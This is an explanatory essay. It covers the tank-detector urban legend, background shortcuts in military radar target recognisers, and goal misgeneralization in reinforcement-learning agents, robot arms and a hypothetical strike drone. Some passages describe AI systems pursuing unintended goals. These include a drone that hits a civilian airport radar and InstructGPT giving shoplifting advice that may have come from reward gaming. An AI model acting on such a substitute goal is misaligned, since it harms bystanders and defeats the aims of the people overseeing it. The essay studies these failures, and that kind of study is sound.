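The earliest printed version that searchers have found is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), by Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. The paper sets the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. In it, the army wanted a network that could recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees, so researchers photographed some woods without tanks and then the same woods with tanks. The trained network told the two sets apart, even in pictures it had not seen in training. To check the result, the researchers took more pictures in the same woods, and the network failed completely. Someone finally noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

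The story shows how a network can pass a test without learning its task. Engineers usually hold back some of their pictures for testing. In the story, the held-back pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so shadows predicted the right answer in both sets. A network that detected shadows instead of tanks would fail only on new pictures in which sunshine and tanks no longer went together.

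Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that such a network had generalised, but grouped pictures differently from the way people do. They thought a network would group them as people do only if it resembled the human brain in size, structure and socialisation.

They called the story a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

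### Versions that disagree

The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions from 1992 to 2017 in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The tellers include Fraser (1998), a computing course at Rice University, Gordon Rugg in a statistics textbook, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a video, and Blay Whitby in a beginner's guide to AI. They disagree about almost everything:

| Version | Setting | What the network learned | How the mistake came out |
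|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | The army, in the perceptron's early days | Shadows | More pictures from the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon, in the 1980s | The colour of the sky | New photographs ordered by the Pentagon |
| Rice University, 2002 | The US military, in Desert Storm | Clean publicity photos versus fuzzy spy photos | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
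| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | Sunny Arizona versus the gloomy winter steppe | A failed demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | An unnamed American research institution | A darker roll of film | Researchers found out within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | An unnamed research team | The angle of morning shadows | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |

The number of photographs ranges from 100 to thousands across versions of the story. The tanks are in sunshine in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's version and under cloud in Fraser's. One man told Branwen that in 1984 he had heard the story told about pigeons instead of neural networks.

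Some versions of the story describe a different fault, where the network fails on photographs held back from the original collection. That would be overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples without learning a rule that works on others. A network that had learned the weather would still classify the held-back photographs correctly.

Colonel Hamilton's drone story also changed as it spread, but readers could check each retelling against the Royal Aeronautical Society's written summary. The tank story has no such document. Branwen found that tellers who cite a source cite a fairly recent one, such as Dreyfus, which leads to nothing earlier. Readers also searched for the origin in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and could trace the story back only to 1992.

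### Philco's tank detector

A commenter on Kaufman's post found a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall that may well describe the original project. They worked at the electronics company Philco, which was developing machines for the US Army to find tanks in aerial photographs. Their film came from a U-2 spy plane that had photographed tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York.

The machine examined a small piece of a photograph in which any tank was already in a standard position. It enhanced the edges, reduced the picture to a grid of 1s and 0s, and divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks. Each block counted as a vote for "tank" or "no tank". Kanal and Randall used 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without to set the rule for each block's vote, then tested the machine on another 50 of each. Every test picture with a tank received at least 11 votes for "tank", and none without a tank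 received more than 7.

Some versions of the story use the same numbers as the Philco experiment. In Fraser's version, the researchers take 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and lock half of each group in a vault for testing. Such round numbers could match by chance. If they don't, details of the Philco experiment reached later tellers through a source other than Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who give no numbers.

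Philco's perfect test result doesn't show that its machine had learned to recognise tanks, because the network in the story passed its first test too. The preprocessing is better evidence. A Philco report from 1962, which Branwen quotes, notes that an operation called the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest form, the Laplacian replaces the brightness f of each point with

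L = f(up) + f(down) + f(left) + f(right) − 4f,

where the first four terms are the brightness of the neighbouring points. If every point gets brighter by the same amount c, the neighbours add 4c and the last term subtracts 4c, so L doesn't change. A point of brightness 40 surrounded by 60s gives 80, and so does a point of 140 surrounded by 160s. A machine that receives only L therefore can't sort photographs by their overall brightness.

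The Philco machine could still detect shadows, because a sharp shadow has edges and the Laplacian preserves edges. The preprocessing therefore makes Minsky's version very unlikely for this machine, but it doesn't exclude Dreyfus and Dreyfus's. The evidence against their version is weaker. Branwen judges that the lighting was similar in all the photographs, and infers that the plane flew too low for clouds to appear. Such a low flight is hard to reconcile with a U-2, which normally flies far above the clouds. But a U-2 could not have photographed tanks or woods through a thick overcast, so neither set is likely to have come from a heavily clouded day.

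In 1991, Kanal wrote that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports, which prevented his team from publishing the results. The funding they had been promised then went to a group working on an optical method. He may be biased, since he was describing his own work, and the Army may have classified the reports for reasons other than success. Still, he mentions no failure, and neither he nor the 1964 paper mentions the later test on new photographs that, in the story, exposes the mistake.

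### Fredkin's question

The story's detail about sunny and cloudy days may come from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In 2013 he emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had often used the story, and said that it came from him. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk, he said it was obvious that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

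Branwen proposes that Fredkin was responding to the Philco work. The speakers could not have settled the question on the spot, and as people repeated the story, they gradually turned a possible flaw into a real one. Because the Army had classified the later results, the Philco team could not easily correct the rumour. People then added an explanation of how the researchers discovered the mistake, and Dreyfus made the story famous.

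The place and approximate date fit, since Kanal and Randall had a paper on target detection at an electronics convention in Los Angeles in August 1964, but other details fit less well. "Random net" suggests a network with randomly chosen connections, whereas Philco's machine used a fixed arrangement of blocks. Fredkin also remembered two pictures of the same field, not 200 small samples. He may have heard another team, or he may have misremembered the details after fifty years.

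Fredkin claimed to have seen a difference in lighting between the pictures, but he did not claim to know what the network had learned. If he remembered correctly, at least one team in the 1960s showed an audience pictures with the same flaw as those in the story.

### What the missing sources can prove

The case against the story is that it lacks sources and its versions contradict each other, but neither proves that no such failure occurred. The contradictions show that people invented details, which they also do when retelling true stories. Kaufman noted that even the earliest tellers doubted the story, that it lets an audience feel superior to the experts, and that nobody who worked on such a project had come forward. He also assumed at first that the event could have happened only five to ten years before 1992, but he dropped that assumption when he learned of the Philco paper.

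Branwen argues that if another Army project were the origin of the story, spin-offs or declassified reports should have surfaced by now. Some reports of similar work have surfaced, but slowly. O'Connor's *Undercover Algorithm* (2022) describes secret work on the perceptron between 1963 and 1966 at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed American spy-plane and satellite film. O'Connor found no earlier published record that American intelligence had evaluated the perceptron. A 1966 contract document that he quotes lists four other recognition systems, including the Army's Tactical Target Recognizer, and attributes "serious deficiencies" to all the systems developed by then. The quoted passage doesn't specify the deficiencies.

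The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) describes another learning machine, Conflex I. A contractor whose name remains censored later simulated Conflex on a computer and trained it to separate tanks from background. The *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) reports that the program correctly labelled 88.9 percent of the tanks but only 61.4 percent of the backgrounds, a weighted average of 84.3 percent. If the weights reflect the number of pictures, about five in six showed tanks, so a program that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83 percent.

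The contractor also complained that each company seemed to choose test photographs that suited its own recogniser, "since good results promote any program". The report called for a shared library of film that covered different seasons, surroundings and film quality.

None of these documents describes a network that learned the weather. They do show that others besides Philco trained machines on tanks, and that some military work on neural networks was not made public for decades, so a failure like the one in the story could have happened without a public record. Branwen's conclusion that it "probably never happened" is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule it out.

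### Should people keep telling it?

Many people who tell the story know it may be false. Fraser wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. Yudkowsky called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". *Tanks A Lot!*, from the programming tutorial SANN, calls the story an urban myth but still tells it, adding a detail about millions of dollars.

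These tellers have a point, because the story's reasoning holds whether or not the events happened. An openly invented example, such as the missile launchers that all stood on concrete, illustrates the same lesson.

Branwen wants people to stop telling the story and use real examples instead. A legend doesn't show how often such failures happen or how serious they are, and engineers who build tools to detect shortcuts need real cases to test them on. He also fears that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot. One of his real cases is the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which had trained on Soviet tanks and sought those out instead of German ones. He worries more about wrong reward functions than about badly chosen pictures, because collecting more data can't correct a wrong reward.

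A modern network is also unlikely to make this exact mistake. Engineers commonly adjust images to a standard brightness before training, and add brightened and darkened copies so that brightness stops predicting the label. They can also make heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. Picasso's developers cited the tank story as a motivation for their heatmap tool and tried it on a picture of a tank. Covering the treads affected the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference.

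Branwen's objection is strongest against people who present the story as history. Linda Null and Julia Lobur tell students in their computing textbook that the US military ran this project. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", with Branwen's sceptical essay attached as a report.

Knowing the story doesn't always prevent the mistake. The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich knew it, but his team still photographed insects one species at a time, and their network learned to recognise the bubbles in the alcohol around the insects. He now advises researchers to randomise the order, even if they don't know what they are controlling for.

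## Have real target recognisers learned the background instead of the target?

Real target recognisers have learned the background, though usually along with the target rather than instead of it. The best evidence comes from MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles that the US military released in the 1990s. Researchers have shown that a program can often name the vehicle in one of these images even when the vehicle is blacked out. Several other researchers have repeated these experiments, whereas nobody can check the story of the network that learned the weather.

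### Ten vehicles on grass

In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies and combines the echoes from along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud. In the image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. The rest is clutter, the grainy echo of grass, soil or trees.

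MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. Its usual benchmark has ten vehicle types, including two kinds of tank, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train recognisers on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep neural networks now score about 99 percent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

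The vehicles stood on flat grassland while the radar imaged them from every side. The programme used three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the images of one vehicle type often show the same background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that patches of grass that look alike to a person can look different on radar, because the height, density and water content of the plants change the echo. The ground around a vehicle can therefore reveal its type. It is unclear exactly how this link arose, because the details of the collection that might explain it are not public.

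### The same grass in training and testing

Schumacher and Rosenbach described the problem in *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, a 2004 NATO symposium paper. They compared results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ, where the clutter was stronger and the vehicles were not always centred. According to Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, that paper and a second in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Both papers warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. Deep networks became common in this field only years later, so the problem isn't limited to them.

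In a survey of work on MSTAR, Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) listed the link between vehicles and backgrounds as one of the dataset's major flaws, because recognisers can score highly even when the vehicle is missing from the image.

An ordinary test can't reveal the fault, for the same reason as in the tank tale. Suppose every image of a T-72 tank was taken on one patch of grass and every image of a BTR-70 troop carrier on another. A recogniser that has learned only the patches would get a perfect score, because the test images show the same patches from an angle 2 degrees lower. To expose the shortcut, a tester would need an image of the troop carrier on the tank's patch.

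### What a trained network relies on

Deep networks can identify the vehicles from clutter too. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on only MSTAR clutter, and it identified the vehicle correctly more than 40 percent of the time. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 MSTAR image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained and tested on these frames was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

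This result shows that the clutter contains information that identifies the vehicle, but a network given the whole image might ignore the clutter. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this by training a network on whole images and then blacking out regions of the test images only. The table shows the share of correct answers for all ten vehicle types together, for the BTR-70, and for the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle.

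| Visible regions | All ten types | BTR-70 | ZSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Target and clutter | 65% | 98% | 72% |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 5% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 4% |
| Target alone | 34% | 6% | 99% |
| Clutter alone | 23% | 70% | 4% |
| Shadow alone | 16% | 2% | 4% |

Overall, hiding the clutter hurt recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle. But the network recognised the ZSU by the vehicle itself and the BTR-70 largely by the ground around it, though it scored nearly the same on whole images of the two.

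These figures are less exact than they look, for two reasons. First, the network was not trained on images with a blacked-out area, so some of its errors may come from the area's unfamiliarity rather than the missing information. Second, Belloni and colleagues note that some radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning. These echoes can appear in the clutter region and carry information about the vehicle's shape. They are less likely to explain the results from Shaya's frames, which begin 48 pixels from the centre of the image, because the vehicles are only about 40 pixels across.

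### Dividing the credit

Li and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a network depends on clutter. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the target (T), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C). Imagine uncovering the three regions one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the network's score rises when the clutter appears. The average rise is the clutter's Shapley value:

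φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(TC) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(SC) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(TSC) − v(TS)]

Here v is the score with only the named regions visible, and ∅ means that none are. Each weight is the fraction of the six possible orders in which that situation occurs. For example, the clutter comes first in two of them, so the first term has a weight of one third.

Belloni and colleagues' accuracies provide a worked example, if a fully hidden image is assumed to score 10 percent. The clutter's value is then ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88 points, the difference between 10 and 98 percent, so the clutter's share is 37.5 percent.

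Li and colleagues used each network's internal score for the correct vehicle instead of its accuracy, and filled hidden regions with random noise. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent, and in four of them it exceeded the target's. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest test accuracy on MSTAR, at 98.2 percent, so choosing among the eight by accuracy would have selected the network that depended most on the background.

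Brightness partly explains this. Each vehicle type has a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, and the ratios in the training images closely match those in the test images. Li and colleagues removed this clue by randomly adjusting the clutter so that the ratio fell within the same 3-decibel range for every type. The clutter's share of the credit fell, but the larger networks still relied on it. The adjustment left the clutter's texture intact, so these networks had probably memorised that as well.

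Not every study has found this effect. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that a network trained on MSTAR used only the target, not the clutter. Its evidence includes heatmaps, but Heiligers and Huizing also used heatmaps in 2018 and found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Both findings may be correct, because networks differ. But a heatmap doesn't show how a network would classify the same vehicle in a different place.

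### Moving the vehicle

Peng and colleagues tested this more directly. They took six trained networks, with accuracies between 96 and 98 percent, and replaced the clutter in the test images with real clutter that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. The vehicles and their shadows stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. The worst affected network, ShuffleNetV2, fell from 96 percent to about 23 percent.

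The networks' accuracy fell by 24 to 73 percentage points even when the ground stayed the same and only its brightness changed, by 3 decibels up or down. That is a rise of about 41 percent or a fall of about 29 percent in signal strength. Rain could plausibly cause such a change, since radar echoes from vegetation depend on its water content.

A recogniser that failed in this way might not look broken to its operator. The MSTAR networks classify each image as one of ten vehicle types, so a network that no longer recognises a tank will still output one of those types.

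### Attempts at repair

One fix is to remove the background from each image before the network processes it. This works if the vehicle is outlined precisely. One network kept its 97.3 percent accuracy on any ground when the outlines came from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. But choosing the right model requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image. When Peng and colleagues used an automatic method that traced the outlines from the images themselves, the network's accuracy fell 41 points after the background changed.

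Their own repair changes the training instead. For each training image, the software makes a copy that keeps the vehicle and its shadow but replaces the clutter with noise or black. Training then penalises the network for any difference between its internal descriptions of the original and the copy, as well as for wrong labels. After this training, new clutter lowered the six networks' accuracy by less than 5 points, and their accuracy on the original images fell by 1.3 points at most. The clutter's Shapley share fell below 10 percent in all six. Brighter clutter still lowered the accuracy of three networks by 17 to 22 points. The new clutter also came from the same radar programme, so the test did not include cities or forests.

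Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, add a term to the training loss that strengthens features connected with the vehicle and weakens the rest. They did this after observing that two networks did better on tightly cropped MSTAR images than on whole ones. Shaya found a small difference in the opposite direction, 98.5 percent on cropped images and 99.1 percent on whole ones, so the effect of background on the ordinary test score seems to depend on the network and how it is trained.

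Another remedy is to use more varied pictures, but variety doesn't remove a shortcut if each vehicle's particular surroundings appear in both the training and test images. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly because of MSTAR's background problem. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The standard test divides the images at random, so the same settings appear in training and testing. On that test, Shaya's network still scored 63.3 percent with the vehicle blacked out, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

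A harder test trains networks on sandstone and bare soil, then tests them in the other three settings. Shaya's results show the background clue turning from a help into a hindrance:

| What the network received | Accuracy in the training settings | Accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

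Removing most of the background raised accuracy in new settings by 8 points, so the shortcut had been lowering accuracy there. But it explains only part of the drop, because accuracy still fell by 64 points without the distant background. Buildings and trees in the new settings partly hide some vehicles and add echoes, which makes the vehicles look different. The 8 points may understate the shortcut's effect, because the square that Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so more than two-thirds of the square was still ground.

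A larger model did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images before Shaya trained it on these tasks. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than the network first trained on ordinary photographs. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so the usual benchmark figure would not have revealed that SARATR-X relied more on the background. Shaya suggests that the earlier training made SARATR-X good at modelling the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

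### The Air Force recogniser of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a military recogniser that had failed a trial. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) relayed it. The experimental program first received angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile from one sensor. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was about 25 percent accurate on the new data.

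The 90 percent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test result or the Air Force's own estimate. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and found this more worrying than its low accuracy. An operator who trusted the figure would expect about 10 wrong answers in every 100 but get about 75.

Ordinary distribution shift is enough to explain the failure. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and a missile looks different from above than at a slant. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One quoted, gave the same general explanation, that a program trained mostly on one kind of view becomes brittle. Neither mentioned the background. Reliance on the background could have contributed, but testing for it would require hiding or replacing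 the background and running the program again, and no such test is public.

Shaya's experiments with viewing angle show how much this kind of shift can reduce accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, networks averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The last figure is probably close to the Air Force's only by coincidence, because the sensors and tasks differed. A shortcut can also make confidence in an answer misplaced. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. When the gap for those ten was 45 degrees, the network recognised them only 9 percent of the time and labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the other 30. It had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of the types it had seen from there.

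### From research images to the field

Nobody has publicly traced an accident in the field to a background shortcut. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR are research collections, and the Air Force program was experimental. Armies train their recognisers on their own images, and outsiders can't check how varied those are. The images may be more varied than MSTAR's, but varied images of enemy equipment are hard to get. Developers of driverless cars can photograph as many pedestrians as they like, whereas pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce and often show only one kind of view.

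The benchmarks also don't measure the error that would matter most for an unintended engagement, which is mistaking something else for a target. Every MSTAR test image contains one of the ten listed vehicles, so a recogniser never has to reject a tractor or a bus. A program that had learned to associate a certain kind of ground with tanks might mistake a tractor on that ground for a tank, but an MSTAR score can't show how often.

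The lack of known accidents is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because an ordinary investigation would be unlikely to detect a shortcut. Investigators would need a working copy of the recogniser and the images it received before the attack. They could then place the same object on different ground and see whether the recogniser's label changed. No published account of the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia describes such a test.

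## Can a weapon trained on the right objective still pursue the wrong goal?

A weapon trained on the right objective could still pursue the wrong goal if another goal earned the same reward throughout its training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Researchers first demonstrated it in simulated games and by 2026 had measured something very similar in real robot arms, but nobody has publicly reported it in a weapon.

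### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstrations. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same score.

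After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin, so it had mostly been collecting coins by accident.

The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent to find coins anywhere.

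To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The same training run had also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the agent had.

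### Following the wrong leader

Langosco and colleagues designed CoinRun's levels to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also found a case that arose unintentionally, in an agent that another team had trained. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied it. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, but doing so was the easiest way to learn the order.

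Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it around obstacles, losing points along the way, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour. For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a capability failure, and lost far fewer points.

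### Robot arms that return to the old place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, but the best recent evidence comes from robots. Vision-language-action models control these robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learn largely by copying demonstrations. The demonstrations were correct, but each scene usually came with only one task, so a robot could succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction.

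Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this on real robots. They kept each scene the same but asked for a different object, which the robot could see and reach. One model, π0.5, picked up the requested object in 5.8 percent of trials and the usual one in 74.2 percent. For a second, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3 and 90.8 percent. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot policy that puts fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot reached for the usual one in all ten trials. When the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of two objects, the robot grasped the right one in 3 of 18 trials.

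A drone with this fault could receive an order to attack one vehicle and fly accurately into another.

These robots may be repeating memorised movements rather than pursuing a goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. After the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

There is evidence that at least one model can do more than repeat what it did in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another in simulation. Five of six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues later raised its rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0 to 52.6 percent by adjusting how the instruction influenced its movements, without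 any retraining. π0.5 could therefore do the intended task much more often than it did, as Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires. An older model, π0, never reached the moved object in the researchers' tests, even when they blocked parts of the instruction's influence, so it may have been unable to do the task.

### A drone that learned to find radars

The same failure could arise in a weapon, such as a hypothetical drone that engineers train in simulation to destroy enemy missile launchers. The drone earns 1 point if it explodes with a launcher inside its blast radius, and loses 10 points if it hits anything civilian. This reward function matches what the engineers want. But in the simulator, every launcher stands beside the radar that guides its missiles, and there is nothing civilian to hit, so the penalty never applies.

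The radar is easier to find than the launcher because it is tall and gives off a strong signal, while the launcher sits under camouflage netting. Suppose a drone that looks for launchers succeeds in 95 percent of training flights, and one that looks for radars succeeds in 99 percent because its explosion also destroys the launcher next to the radar. A reward function that correctly rewards destroying the launcher would then favour the drone that pursues the wrong goal, finding radars.

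More varied training would remove this advantage. If the launcher stood apart from the radar in a share α of the training flights, the radar-seeking drone would score

0.99 × (1 − α),

which stays above 0.95 until α reaches about 4 percent. A drone that used the radar to find the area and then looked for the launcher could do better than either, but that behaviour is harder to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it relies on simpler features or offers more frequent feedback than the intended one.

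In the war, a launcher drives off alone into a wood, and the only radar within range belongs to a civilian airport. The drone flies low along a valley to stay out of sight, goes around an anti-aircraft gun and hits the airport's radar, even though the reward function it was trained on would score this flight at −10 points.

The low score distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, which would earn a high one. An investigator who had the flight record and the reward function could calculate the score after the accident. The two failures are harder to tell apart when people supply the rewards. Shah and colleagues could not decide which one led InstructGPT, a language model, to give detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its human raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded such an answer. The same doubt would arise if officers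 had trained the drone by rating its flights.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the same structure as the drone example. A simulated mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which usually lay on a dish. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only if the cheese was away from the dish in at least about 1 percent of the mazes. In two other tasks, the figure was about 10 percent. The mouse's input showed the cheese as clearly as the dish, so a drone looking for camouflaged launchers might need more than 1 percent.

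The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one object in a maze, or first one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a score for each object, much like a chess rating, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. A drone trained first on radars because they were easy, and only later on launchers, might therefore still favour radars.

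It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

### The Soviet anti-tank dogs

Animals can also learn something other than what their trainers intended. Writers on AI, including Gwern Branwen, often cite the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War. In the usual account, trainers kept the dogs hungry and put food under tanks, so that in battle the dogs would carry mines under German tanks. But the training tanks were Soviet and ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol, and the dogs supposedly followed the familiar smell of diesel to Soviet tanks.

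The Soviet anti-tank dog programme is well documented. Tank Archives (2014), a blog that translates Soviet military records, published a Red Army document about trials of the dogs' explosive pouches. A diagram gives the device's weight as about 4.5 kilograms, and the document mentions a production run of 3,000. The trials took place well before the German invasion of 1941, which contradicts the claim that the Red Army improvised the programme in desperation.

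The story about the smell is much weaker. Tank Archives regards it as a rumour that the document disproves. It also fits poorly with the tanks of the time, because the Red Army began training the dogs in the 1930s, when most of its tanks, including the common T-26, had petrol engines. Popular accounts cite a 2002 encyclopedia of weapons for it, not a wartime report. Other details of the programme have also spread without much checking. *The use of combat anti-tank dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) compared German combat reports with Soviet archives and called the figure of more than 300 destroyed German tanks a persistent myth.

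In a widely repeated account of the first 30 dogs at the front, four set off their mines near German tanks, while six ran back and exploded in Soviet trenches. The dogs had trained on stationary tanks that didn't fire, and moving, firing tanks frightened them. If this account is accurate, most of these dogs had a different problem, a capability failure, because they could not do the job under battle conditions.

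Even if the story about the smell were true, it would not be a clear example of goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself was wrong. The trainers fed the dogs for going under Soviet tanks, and the dogs then did exactly that. For the case to match the radar-seeking drone, the trainers would have had to feed the dogs only under German tanks that always stood beside something else, such as a field kitchen, and the dogs would then have had to run to kitchens.

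### Wrong goal or wrong label?

Researchers disagree about whether a recogniser that has learned a shortcut, such as the radar networks that relied on the grass around a vehicle, has a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues think it can be described as having one. One of their examples is a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. All its training pictures of wolves contained snow, and it labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Its behaviour fits the task "detect snow", which is enough to count as a wrong goal under their definition.

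The definition that Langosco and colleagues use is harder for a recogniser to meet. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ through its environment. One is that the agent was steering toward some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed table of reactions, like a simple device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

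p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

meaning that the path is more likely under the first explanation. The researchers tried this on scripted paths through a grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent. One that wandered at random until it happened upon a memorised route had a probability of about 7 percent. A recogniser outputs a label and stops, so it has no path to test. Langosco and colleagues say that capability and goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning.

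Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus commented on the tank story that the network had generalised, but by its own definition of "type". This suggests a third reading, in which the network had both the skill and a correct goal but learned a different concept from its makers'. On this reading, the training pictures did not favour the makers' concept over the one it learned.

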